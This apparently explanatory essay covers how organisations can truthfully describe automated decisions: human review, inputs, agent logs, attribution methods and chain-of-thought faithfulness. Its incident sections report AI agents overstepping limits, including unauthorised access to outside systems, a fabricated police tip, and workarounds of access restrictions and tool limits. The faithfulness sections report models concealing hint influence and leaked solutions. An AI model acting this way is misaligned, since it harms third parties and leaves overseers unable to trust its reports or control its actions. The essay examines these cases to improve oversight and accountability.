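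An organisation can apply Huttner's test before launch, when there are no approval rates to study. But the test could miss SCHUFA, which also supplied only a number, and it would treat an office as automated even if its staff seriously reconsidered every case. The CJEU's approach avoids both mistakes but requires evidence of how people use the system. A sensible rule would use Huttner's test for the first description and require the organisation to correct that description once it has this evidence.

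Winston Maxwell, another legal scholar cited by the Defender, thinks the people who review results must also know the algorithm's characteristics and limits and consider whether a case is unusual. A loan officer who doesn't know when the network tends to go wrong can do little except confirm its results. Maxwell adds that officials may have to justify rejecting a recommendation but not accepting it, which gives them another reason to accept.

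People also influence the outcome before any application arrives, through the design of the algorithm. Sciences Po Bordeaux, a selective university institute, ranks applicants with its own algorithm, which compares each student's grades with the class average. The education ministry's standard tool uses the grades alone. In 2023, students from a scheme for widening access made up 19 per cent of those eligible under the institute's algorithm and 3 per cent under the ministry's. The designer of the institute's algorithm calls this "a sociological choice". If the institute described the role of its admissions board but left out this choice, applicants would not learn of the human decision that probably affected them most.

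### What information the system used

A description of a system's inputs can easily confuse its training data, the data it can access, and the data it used in a particular case. The lender's network was trained on records of past loans. The software around it may have access to much more, such as every customer's card spending. The network used two hundred entries to produce one applicant's estimate. Examining the training data can reveal that the developer had few examples of self-employed people, and a list of what the system can access matters for privacy and security. But an applicant who wants to dispute a refusal mostly needs the entries used in her case.

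The lender can list this network's inputs exactly. It saves the two hundred values with the source and date of each, which is roughly what the French decree means by the data processed and their sources. The record doesn't show how much each value mattered, which is a question about reasoning. But it is enough to reveal a missed payment that belongs to someone else, an error that would distort the three-weight formula's result as badly as the network's.

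Organisations sometimes have reasons to keep even the list of inputs secret. The Defender reports that Cada, the French commission on access to public documents, refused to release the variables behind the family benefit fund's current risk scores because fraudsters could use them to avoid inspection. Cada approved the release of variables from models no longer in use, but claimants still cannot see the variables now used to score them.

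Stating the inputs is much harder with an AI agent, a language model that carries out a task in several steps using tools such as search engines and databases. Suppose the lender asks an agent to prepare a recommendation on the applicant. The agent requests her credit file and searches the lender's policy manual, and the search software returns five passages out of thousands. The agent then opens her employer's website, runs an affordability calculator and writes itself a summary. In the final step, it consults only that summary.

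Nobody wrote down this list of inputs beforehand, and a second run might produce a different one. The employer may change its website the next day. The summary may omit the sentence in the policy manual that would have helped the applicant. The agent may also write that her employer's industry is in decline, a claim it picked up in training that appears in none of the documents. A lender that says its agent "uses your credit file and our lending policy" leaves out the website, the summary and the agent's training.

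To state what an agent used in a particular case, the lender would need a log containing:

- the exact version of the model and the instructions it received;
- every retrieved passage and tool output as the model received it, with its source and the time (a link isn't enough, because pages change);
- every intermediate summary, and which later steps relied on it;
- every action the agent took outside the system, such as a message or a submitted form;
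- what the loan officer saw, how long they had it open and what they changed.

With such a log, the lender could truthfully list all the text the model received, but couldn't say which of that text influenced the recommendation or what the model added from its training. The log would also contain a lot of personal information, so the lender would have to protect it and decide when to delete it.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), by Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, describes four cybersecurity tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, which was false because a configuration mistake had connected the models to the open internet.

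Anthropic found three of the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, the stored records of what the models received and did. The scan missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff came across these in August while gathering material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial filter flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude itself reviewed, and the search found no further cases as serious.

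A record of the January incident existed for about seven months before anyone noticed it. It would have been much easier to check the description first by trying to open an outside website from the test environment.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the town of Minab. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) reports that more than 150 people died, including at least 123 children. The US military was using Maven, a targeting system from the data company Palantir. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time.

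The fullest account of what went wrong comes from a Bloomberg investigation in September. According to Torpey, it cited officials involved in an internal Pentagon review who described a series of preventable failures. *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, a French summary of the investigation, lists faulty intelligence, outdated images and excessive use of Maven. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

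David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that AI had helped with the targeting but that he believed a human had made the final decision, EconoTimes reports.

The two accounts don't necessarily conflict. Maven could have worked exactly as Palantir designed it and still recommended a school after taking in old images, and an officer could then have approved the strike. That would fit what the officials described, and Petraeus would also be right.

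Very little is officially known about the part AI played. The Pentagon began an investigation in March and interviewed service members who had taken part, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). On 23 October, EconoTimes reported that the inquiry was still unpublished and the role of AI unresolved. A UN mission has reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, but those findings don't establish what Maven or Claude did.

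If the officials are right, one thing missing was the age of the images, which is information about the system's inputs. A rule could have required every recommended target to include the date and source of its evidence. Maven's operators could have complied without understanding how any model worked, and the officer would have had a clear reason to look again, though he or she could still have ignored the date.

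The public also lacks a true account of Maven's role. Before the war, the military could have written that "a human makes the final decision," and that might have been accurate for every strike without showing whether officers ever rejected a recommendation. Records of review times and rejected targets would show this, and a requirement to describe the system could have made the military keep them.

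Claude's role is harder to describe. A general description written in advance might have stated that Claude summarises intelligence reports, but it could not have stated what Claude did, if anything, in a particular strike. Only a log of that strike could show that, and Anthropic may not have access to one if its model runs inside another company's product on a military network. A requirement that applied only to the developer would have achieved little here. The requirement would have to bind the military, which could show the logs to an inspector with security clearance if it couldn't publish them.

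### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model was in an automated exercise that involved "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". One page contained the police's tip form. The model filled it in, claiming to have seen someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page didn't describe a suspect.

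The police learned of it when Anthropic told them on 7 October. They then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam and never passed on to detectives. They called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", though by these dates it was closer to three months.

Anthropic disclosed the case two days later in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), along with other actions on real websites, some of them run by government agencies. Claude had also exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits on its own web tool. The company judged the cases to have "minimal real-world impact". That seems fair for the murder tip, but the website, not Anthropic, kept the tip from detectives by marking it as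 spam.

The Philadelphia case lacked a description of the system's role, meaning what it could do to the outside world. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they "did not rule out form submissions". An honest description would have needed a sentence like "this system opens random live websites and may send in their forms". Someone at Anthropic would probably have objected to that sentence, so writing the description beforehand might well have prevented the harm.

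It would have worked less well for the restricted data and the link shorteners. Before those runs, Anthropic would presumably have described what Claude could reach by listing the access rules it had set. Claude then got around some of those rules, so the list would have been wrong by the end of the run. Fortune reports that the company calls this behaviour "persistence", meaning that the model works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given. An organisation using such an agent has to test what the agent can reach, and then keep monitoring it.

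In the Philadelphia case, Anthropic could easily establish the inputs afterwards by comparing the tip with the page and seeing that the "description" had no source. But a description requirement doesn't make anyone do this check, and a rule that applied only from a product's release would not have covered this exercise. Anthropic has since switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

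## What counts as a true reason from a scoring model

Good records can show what the lender's network contributed and which two hundred entries it used. The lender still has to tell the refused applicant why those entries led to a refusal, and American law requires its reasons to be accurate. Several methods can work out the reasons when a model turns a fixed list of facts into a score, but they often give different answers.

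In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish between an explanation's faithfulness, which is how well it matches what the model did, and its plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

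An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional question-answering system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would make better decisions by trusting the answers with highlighted words, although the highlights don't show how the system reached those answers. So the lender can't show that its reasons are true by asking whether applicants or loan officers found them helpful.

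A complete explanation contains everything someone needs to work out the result, while a contrastive explanation covers only why the model gave this result rather than another. Refused applicants mostly want the contrastive kind, because they want to know why the lender turned them down when it approved other people. Such an explanation can leave out nearly everything about the model and still be faithful, but it needs something to compare the applicant with.

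### One refusal, two main reasons

Suppose the lender replaces its network with a scorecard that anyone can follow:

$$\text{score} = 10 \times \text{income} + 12 \times \text{years of credit history}$$

Income is measured in tens of thousands of dollars, and the lender approves anyone who scores at least 80. An applicant who earns $30,000 and has one year of credit history scores 30 + 12 = 42, so the lender refuses her, and she asks for the main reason.

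The lender could compare her with the average applicant, who earns $50,000 and has three years of history, or with the people who only just passed, who on average earn $60,000 and have two years of history.

| Comparison | Points lost on income | Points lost on history | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average applicant | 10 × (5 − 3) = 20 | 12 × (3 − 1) = 24 | Credit history |
| Applicants who just passed | 10 × (6 − 3) = 30 | 12 × (2 − 1) = 12 | Income |

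American law accepts both comparisons. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the official interpretations of Regulation B, a lender may pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for people at or slightly above the pass mark. It may instead compare the applicant with the average for all applicants, or use any other method that produces substantially similar results to either. The lender's duty to name every principal reason is hard to apply when two approved methods identify different main factors.

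A lender can list both factors if there are only two, but it can't list two hundred, because the comment advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. The choice of comparison then affects which factors get into the letter. A lender that chose the comparison separately for each applicant could always give the less embarrassing reason. To prevent this, it would have to choose one comparison before it receives any applications.

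The applicant could also ask what would have got her the loan. She was 38 points short, so she would have passed with an income of $68,000 or with a little over four years of credit history. Both answers are true, but they don't identify the main reason unless someone decides which change is bigger.

Everyone can see this scorecard's whole calculation, but it still has no single main reason until someone chooses a comparison. For some applicants, the choice doesn't matter. Someone who earns $10,000 and has two years of history loses the most points on income under either comparison, so the lender can call income the main reason with little risk of misleading anyone.

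### Shapley values and LIME

The lender's network doesn't award separate points for income and history, because the effect of each input depends on the others. Feature attribution methods divide the network's result among its inputs anyway. The best known uses the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s for dividing a team's winnings among its members:

$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

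- $\phi_j$ is the share of the result that goes to input $j$, such as income.
- $N$ is the set of all $n$ inputs, and $S$ is any group of them that leaves out $j$.
- $v(S)$ is the model's average result when the inputs in $S$ have the applicant's values and the rest have values from a comparison group, called the baseline.
- The square bracket is the change in the result when input $j$ also switches to the applicant's value.
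- The fraction is a weight. If the inputs switch over one at a time in random order, it is the chance that exactly the inputs in $S$ switch before $j$.

In the scorecard example, the baseline is the average applicant, who scores 86. Switching income first lowers the score from 86 to 66, and switching it after history lowers the score from 62 to 42. The change is −20 in both cases, so the Shapley value is −20 for income, and for history it is −24. These match the shortfalls in the table. If the baseline is instead the people who just passed, the formula gives −30 for income and −12 for history. The Shapley value doesn't determine which comparison is right, because the user has to supply the baseline.

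The Shapley formula adds another convention when inputs interact. Suppose the lender deducts a further 10 points from anyone who has both an income under $40,000 and less than two years of history. The formula assigns half of that penalty to each fact, so income's share becomes −25 and history's becomes −29. An even split is reasonable, but the scorecard itself doesn't divide the penalty.

Filling in the missing values causes a further problem. If the lender takes them from random past applicants, it creates impossible people, such as a 20-year-old with 25 years of credit history, and the network's estimates for such people mean very little. The lender could instead take values only from people who resemble the applicant on the facts already switched over. But then an input that the model ignores can get a share merely because it is correlated with one that the model uses. *Impossibility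 Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work showing that a completely irrelevant input can get a large share.

With two hundred inputs there are also more than $10^{60}$ possible groups $S$, too many to try, so SHAP, the most widely used software for this purpose, usually estimates the values from a sample.

LIME, another popular tool, fits a simple model to the network's behaviour near one applicant. Long, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI*, class it among the local methods, which explain single predictions and not the whole model. It makes thousands of slightly altered copies of the applicant's file, runs each copy through the network, and looks for a simple formula $g$ that gives similar results:

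$$\min_g\;\sum_z \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z)\bigr)^2+\Omega(g)$$

Here $f(z)$ is the network's result for an altered copy $z$, and $g(z)$ is the simple formula's result. The weight $\pi_x(z)$ is larger for copies closer to the real applicant $x$, and the penalty $\Omega(g)$ keeps the formula short. LIME then presents the formula's coefficients as the explanation. The user has to choose how wide a range around the applicant to weight heavily. A narrow range describes the effect of tiny changes, while a wide one can smooth over sharp shifts in the network's results that affected this applicant.

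### When the tools disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use such tools at work. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against the same refusal in another.

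The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on four datasets. One contained seven facts about each of 4,937 criminal defendants, and another twenty facts about each of 1,000 German loan applicants. For a neural network trained on the defendant data, ten of the 15 pairs of methods tended to rank the facts in opposite orders for a number of defendants. The methods generally disagreed more on the loan data, and they disagreed at least as much about neural networks as about simpler models. On news articles, where each word was an input, most pairs agreed on the positions of fewer than a tenth of the top words.

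Much of this disagreement could arise even if every method were working correctly. Applied to the two-factor scorecard, without the extra penalty, four of the calculations behind these tools give:

| Method | Income | History | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 10 | 12 | Points gained per extra unit |
| Gradient × input | 30 | 12 | Points the applicant earned |
| Shapley, average applicant | −20 | −24 | Gap from the average applicant |
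| Shapley, just passed | −30 | −12 | Gap from people who just passed |

All eight numbers are correct. They differ on which factor matters more, and even on whether income helped or hurt the applicant, because they measure different things. The gradient also depends on the units. If the lender recorded income in thousands of dollars instead of tens of thousands, the gradient for income would be 1 instead of 10.

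So a lender whose tools disagree can't tell whether any of them has misdescribed the network. Krishna and colleagues suspect that complex models are harder to approximate, which would lead different tools to produce explanations that are false in different ways. The lender can check the tools against the scorecard's formula, but it has no such formula for a network.

Practitioners have no good way to choose between conflicting explanations. In a second study, 25 people from universities and companies compared pairs of explanations for the same defendant, and in 68 per cent of their answers they said the two mostly or completely disagreed. When they had to pick one, some preferred the method with the better theory or the newer paper, and others preferred the explanation that matched their intuition. Matching intuition tests whether an explanation is plausible, not whether it describes the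 model faithfully. The paper also reports that 86 per cent used arbitrary rules of thumb or didn't know how to resolve disagreements, but only 14 people are behind that figure, so the exact percentage means little.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation tools agree more about them. This could spare a lender some awkward decisions and might produce simpler models. But two tools can agree and both be wrong, so agreement produced by training is poor evidence that either tool is faithful.

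### Why a share is not advice

An applicant who learns that her short credit history lowered her score the most will probably assume that a longer one would raise it. She would be right with the scorecard, but the Shapley value doesn't establish this for a neural network.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove a result about every attribution method with two properties. The first, which they call completeness, is that the shares add up to the difference between the applicant's result and the baseline's average result. The second is that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, an input's share depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, another common method, have both properties. Completeness doesn't make an explanation complete in the ordinary sense, since nobody can rebuild the model from the shares.

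Suppose someone uses the shares to decide whether a small rise in income would raise or lower an applicant's score. Sensitivity is the chance of a right answer for one kind of model, and specificity is the chance of a right answer for the other, each in the worst case. For any model class about as flexible as ordinary neural networks, the theorem states that

$$\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}\le 1.$$

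A coin toss is right half the time in both cases, so it also achieves 1. In the worst case, therefore, the shares are no better than guessing.

For example, suppose two models use only income, and an applicant on $30,000 is compared with a baseline of $50,000. In the first model, the score rises steadily from 30 to 50 as income rises from $30,000 to $50,000. In the second, it falls from 30 to 25 as income rises to $35,000, then climbs steeply to 50. Income's share is −20 in both models, because the share depends only on the two end points. But an extra $5,000 would raise the applicant's score by 5 points under the first model and lower it by 5 under the second.

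The theorem covers the worst case, and real networks may never behave that way. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, including one on credit approval. They used explanation methods to predict whether raising an input slightly would increase the output, and whether the output responded to that input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the case in question, including LIME, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did much better than chance on images.

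This is a problem for anyone who uses SHAP to advise applicants, but less so for a lender that uses it to comply with Regulation B. The methods in the CFPB's comment identify where an applicant fell furthest below other people, which is close to what a Shapley value measures. They don't identify what she should change. The lender's statement could be true and the applicant could still draw the wrong conclusion about what to change, so an honest letter would warn her about this.

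If the lender wants to know what would happen under some change, it can make the change and run the network again. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this brute-force approach and calculate how many runs it needs. For a single input, the chance of detecting an influence with $n$ random trials is at least

$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the smallest change in the output that matters, $\delta$ is how far the input may move, and $L$ is the fastest rate at which the output can change. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, $\delta=0.05$ and $L=1$, five runs give a 92 per cent chance. For ten inputs that change together, a similar chance takes about 20,000 runs, and the number grows exponentially with each further input. The lender can therefore check individual changes cheaply, as the EU's top court suggested for the Austrian phone customer, but it can't explore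 every combination of two hundred inputs.

### Tests on real credit models

In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023) tested explanation tools on American credit data from 2009 to 2017. FinRegLab, a non-profit research organisation, produced the study with two Stanford professors and funding from JPMorgan Chase and others. Seven technology companies applied their tools to the same set of models, and the researchers added some open-source tools. The models ranged from a simple formula to a neural network with hundreds of inputs from people's credit reports.

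Nobody knew the true reasons for the models' refusals, so the researchers tested the consequences of each tool's answers. If a tool attributed a refusal to certain inputs, they checked whether the model also tended to refuse other people with similar values for those inputs. They also changed those inputs in the applicant's favour and measured how far the predicted chance of default fell. A tool passed only if changing the inputs it picked lowered that chance more than changing random inputs did, and more than changing inputs closely correlated with them.

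Some tools passed both tests, even on the complex models, while others did no better than inputs picked at random. The gap between the best and worst tools was wider for complex models, so a lender using a neural network has to choose its tool more carefully than one using a simple formula.

These results look more encouraging than Bilodeau and colleagues', but the two studies asked different questions. Blattner and colleagues knew which direction of change in each input was favourable and tested whether the tools had found the influential inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether the tools could reveal the direction. The direction is obvious for many credit inputs, since few lenders would build a model that rewards missed payments, but it is less obvious for inputs like the number of cards someone holds.

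The better tools mostly agreed with each other, particularly when the researchers treated related inputs as one. For example, a complex model may have separate inputs for mortgage payments that were 30, 60 and 90 days late. One tool might identify the first as the reason and another the third, but if the inputs were grouped, both would give "mortgage delinquency". *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) supports such grouping with a mathematical proof that separate scores for each input cannot capture even some very simple functions of a single group of correlated inputs, whereas scores for whole groups can.

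Grouping makes a reason more reliable but vaguer. An applicant who is told "mortgage delinquency" knows what to look for in her credit file, but "credit history" might cover fifty inputs and give her almost no information. The CFPB objected to "purchasing history" for this reason in a circular it later withdrew. A lender should probably use the narrowest groups on which its better tools agree.

The CFPB had also wanted lenders to validate their approximations, and the FinRegLab tests are a practical way to begin. The tests can expose a bad tool, but Blattner and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove a good one has found the true causes of a refusal, because they only compare tools with each other and with other choices of inputs. The team also couldn't test the last step, in which a lender turns inputs into the sentences that applicants read, because its data provider had hidden the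 names of some inputs.

### Rudin's case for simpler models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that organisations such as lenders should avoid this problem by using models that are interpretable by design. Her main objection to post-hoc explanations is that they "must be wrong". If an explanation matched the original model perfectly, it would be a model that people could understand, and nobody would need the original. If it matches 90 per cent of the time, it is wrong for one person in ten, and nobody can be sure which ones.

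An explanation that reproduces a model's results perfectly may still misdescribe how the model reaches them. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model that included race to approximate COMPAS's scores, and concluded that the scores depended on race. Rudin thinks COMPAS may not use race beyond its correlation with age and criminal history.

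The case against approximations is strong, but "must be wrong" is too broad, because an explanation can leave things out and still be true. A counterfactual about the missed payment can be exactly true, although it is far from complete. Rudin's argument works against presenting a simple model as the network's reasoning, but not against a narrow statement about what the network did.

Rudin also argues that, contrary to common belief, a model people can understand can be as accurate as an opaque one when the data consists of meaningful facts in a table. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the accuracy of different algorithms varied by at most 1 per cent. The team made larger gains by reading the results, finding mistakes in the data and trying again, which was easier with models it could understand. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, yet Rudin reports that a model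 with three rules, based only on age and past crimes, predicts rearrest equally well.

Extra inputs can also make a system less accurate in practice. Rudin points out that if clerks make a typing error in 1 per cent of entries, more than half of COMPAS forms will contain at least one error. For forms with 130 entries and independent errors, the share is about 73 per cent.

Krishna and colleagues, who weren't studying this question, also trained simple and complex models on the same data. The accuracies were:

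| Model | Defendants | German loans |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (like the three-weight formula) | 84% | 74% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 83% | 69% |
| Random forest | 82% | 75% |
| Neural network | 84% | 70% |

The simplest model did about as well as the others, but the loan figures come from a test on only 200 people, so a gap of four percentage points is eight people and could easily be luck. For the defendants, the models predicted COMPAS's own risk category rather than whether anyone reoffended, so the result mainly shows that a simple formula can imitate COMPAS.

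Small differences in accuracy can also matter. A lender with a million applicants a year that improves its accuracy by one percentage point judges ten thousand more of them correctly. Rudin's claim is also mainly about data in tables. She accepts that deep learning has large advantages with images, although she thinks people can build some interpretability into those models too. Many still see a general trade-off, and Long and colleagues warn in their 2025 survey that making a system easier to interpret may make it less accurate.

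Jacovi and Goldberg also warn that "interpretable by design" is a claim that someone still has to check. Researchers once treated "attention", a part of some language-processing networks that gives each word a weight, as a built-in explanation, but later work cast doubt on whether the weights reflected the networks' real reasoning. A weighted sum doesn't have this problem because the weights are the whole calculation, but a sum with two hundred terms can still be too long for anyone to follow.

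Rudin wants her argument made into a rule, which is described in a 2021 survey, *Interpretable machine learning*. Nobody could use a black box for a decision that deeply affects people's lives unless they could prove that no interpretable model is similarly accurate. The survey predicts that black boxes would then rarely, if ever, be used for such decisions.

As written, the rule demands too much. A lender can hardly prove that no interpretable model of similar accuracy exists, only that competent people looked for one and failed. It would also have an incentive not to search hard, since, as Rudin notes, companies can earn more from a secret model than from three rules that anyone can copy. A workable version would let outsiders submit interpretable models, test them on the lender's data, and define in advance how small a difference in accuracy counts as "similar".

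Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), gives milder advice. Organisations that process social or demographic data should prioritise interpretable models and avoid black boxes. If they use one anyway, they should weigh the risks first and tell people that explanation tools don't give a full picture. The ICO also found that some banks and insurers build opaque "challenger" models for comparison while using interpretable ones for customers. These firms already have much of the evidence that Rudin's rule would require, because they can compare the two models' accuracy.

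### What the lender can truthfully write

Jacovi and Goldberg think a strictly faithful explanation of a complex model is a "unicorn", and they want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness instead. A lender can't expect an applicant to understand "this reason is 80 per cent faithful" in a letter, but it can make a narrower statement and say what that statement depends on.

| Statement | When it is true |
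|---|---|
| "Without the missed payment, and with everything else the same, your estimate would have been 9 per cent." | The same version of the network gives 9 per cent when the lender makes that change |
| "Compared with people who only just passed, you lost the most points on income." | The lender's published method gives this answer for that group |
| "For applicants like you, our network behaves roughly like this formula." | The lender says which applicants it means and how large the errors are |
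| "We refused you mainly because of your credit history." | Every reasonable comparison gives the same answer |
| "This formula produced your score." | The lender actually uses the formula |

In the first statement, "everything else the same" may describe an impossible file. If the network has one input for missed payments and another for months since the last missed payment, the lender has to change both. For the second statement, the lender has to fix a baseline, a way of filling in missing values and, for a network, a way of dividing the effects of interactions among the inputs. The lender should publish these choices before it uses the model, and test how often a different reasonable choice would have changed the reasons it gave. If the reasons would have changed for a third of refused applicants, it should give those people both sets.

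A lender using a scorecard can show the applicant how the scorecard produced the estimate and let them check the sum. It can't show how the network combined two hundred entries to reach 12 per cent, but it can truthfully describe how the network's estimate responds to particular changes, or how the applicant differs from other people. Whether that satisfies a description requirement depends on what the rule means by "reasoning". A careful lender can use the network if the rule accepts a true account of its behaviour in the applicant's case, but has to use the scorecard if the rule demands the actual calculation in a form that people can follow.

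## What can truthfully be said about a language model's reasoning

A language model can write out its reasons in English, which the lender's scoring network can't. Suppose the agent from the earlier example reads the applicant's file, writes two pages weighing her debts, her missed payment and her two years in the job, and then recommends refusing her loan. The lender could copy the main points into its letter, and the applicant would find them easier to follow than a list of Shapley values. But the letter would be true only if the two pages described how the model reached its recommendation.

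A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, it runs all the text so far through many layers of calculation to work out how likely each possible next token is. Developers train "reasoning models" to write a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps, before the answer. Those steps become part of the text the model works from, so they can change the answer. But the model also uses the question and any documents supplied with it to calculate every later token, so the answer may depend on something in them that does not appear in the steps.

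### Answers that follow an unmentioned hint

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues tested whether models' stated reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. In one experiment, they showed models several solved multiple-choice questions in which the right answer was always option A, then asked a new question. The models became more likely to answer A, but their chains of thought justified the choice on other grounds. The models tested, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, are long out of date and were not trained to reason at length.

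Yanda Chen and colleagues repeated the test on reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). A researcher asks a multiple-choice question, and the model answers B. The researcher asks again with a hint, such as a professor's opinion that the answer is C, or data that looks like an answer key. If the model now answers C, the hint probably changed its answer, and the researcher checks whether the chain of thought describes the hint's influence.

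$$\text{acknowledgement rate}=\frac{\text{changed answers whose chain of thought acknowledges the hint}}{\text{all answers changed by the hint}}$$

The rate was 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so the length of an explanation is not evidence that it is complete.

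Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a similar test on 12 models with downloadable weights. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and by the main measure the chains of thought acknowledged the hint in 70 per cent of those cases. The rates for individual models ranged from 40 to 90 per cent, and larger models did not acknowledge hints noticeably more often than smaller ones. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 75 per cent, nearly twice the rate Chen and colleagues had found. To explain the difference, Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since, and that the new test used a broader definition of acknowledgement.

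Young also used two methods to judge the same chains of thought. In one, another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, decided whether each chain of thought relied on the hint. The other searched for keywords and passed only the unclear cases to a panel of three models.

| Hint | Acknowledged, by Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, by keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 36% | 69% |
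| A professor's opinion | 54% | 97% |
| Answer key in the question's data | 70% | 60% |
| What the automatic grader expects | 78% | 81% |
| Answer obtained by unauthorised access | 79% | 88% |

The gap is widest for the professor's opinion. If a chain of thought mentions the professor and then appears to work out the same answer independently, it would pass the keyword search, but Sonnet 4 might well fail it. The percentages from these tests therefore depend on the hints and the judge as well as the model, and a developer who quotes one should also state the hints and the judge. Both methods still found that many chains of thought left out something that had changed the answer.

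Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a chain of thought that leaves out the hint may be incomplete without being false, because no short text can contain everything in a calculation spread over billions of weights. They tested three small models, and at least 80 per cent of the chains failed the hint test in every setting. They then replaced each failed chain with three dots. In many settings, this changed more than a fifth of the answers, and in one it changed 60 per cent. Where the answer changed, the chain had contributed to it without mentioning the hint.

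They also asked for many answers to the same question. With 16 attempts, the chance that at least one chain of thought mentioned the professor rose to nearly 90 per cent for one model, but stayed below 50 per cent for the other two. For hints hidden in data tags or in marks beside the options, extra attempts hardly raised the chance of a mention.

Zaman and Srivastava's distinction is fair, but it doesn't help the lender much. Under the official interpretations of Regulation B, a lender may not leave out a principal reason, so an incomplete chain of thought could cause as much legal trouble as a false one. The applicant also received only one recommendation, so she doesn't benefit if the real reason might have appeared in the sixteenth attempt.

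Newer models still leave out important facts about how they did their work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, its September report on the model's tests, describes coding tasks whose solutions were already in the files. The model used a leaked solution without telling the user 70.1 per cent of the time. The test looked at the final message to the user, which may omit something that the chain of thought contains. But a customer who relied on that message would have had a false idea of where the solution came from. Three earlier Claude models had higher rates and three had lower ones, though the sample was too small to show that Mythos 5.1 was really worse than the three with lower rates.

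The chain of thought may also describe a shrinking share of a model's reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model's written reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' did, and that the model can do far more than its predecessors without writing any reasoning. If a model can solve a problem without writing any steps, there is less reason to assume that the steps it does write produced the answer.

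Chains of thought are still useful evidence, and they are sometimes frank. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a coding benchmark attacked the systems of an outside company, Hugging Face. *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that investigators later found one agent had written that this was outside the intended scope, but "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Without that text, investigators would have had only the agent's actions as evidence. The text may not fully explain those actions, but it shows that something in the agent's instructions suggested a limit.

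The lender can say something reliable about its own agent without trusting the chain of thought. In the earlier example, the agent's summary included a claim that the applicant's employer is in a declining industry. The lender could delete that sentence and run the final step again. Because a language model's output varies from run to run, the lender would need perhaps a hundred runs with the sentence and a hundred without. If the model recommends refusal 94 times with it and 51 times without it, the sentence affected the recommendation, even if the two pages of reasoning never mention it. As with the scoring network, this describes the model's behaviour in one case but does not show how the sentence led to the refusal.

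### How the model got from Dallas to Austin

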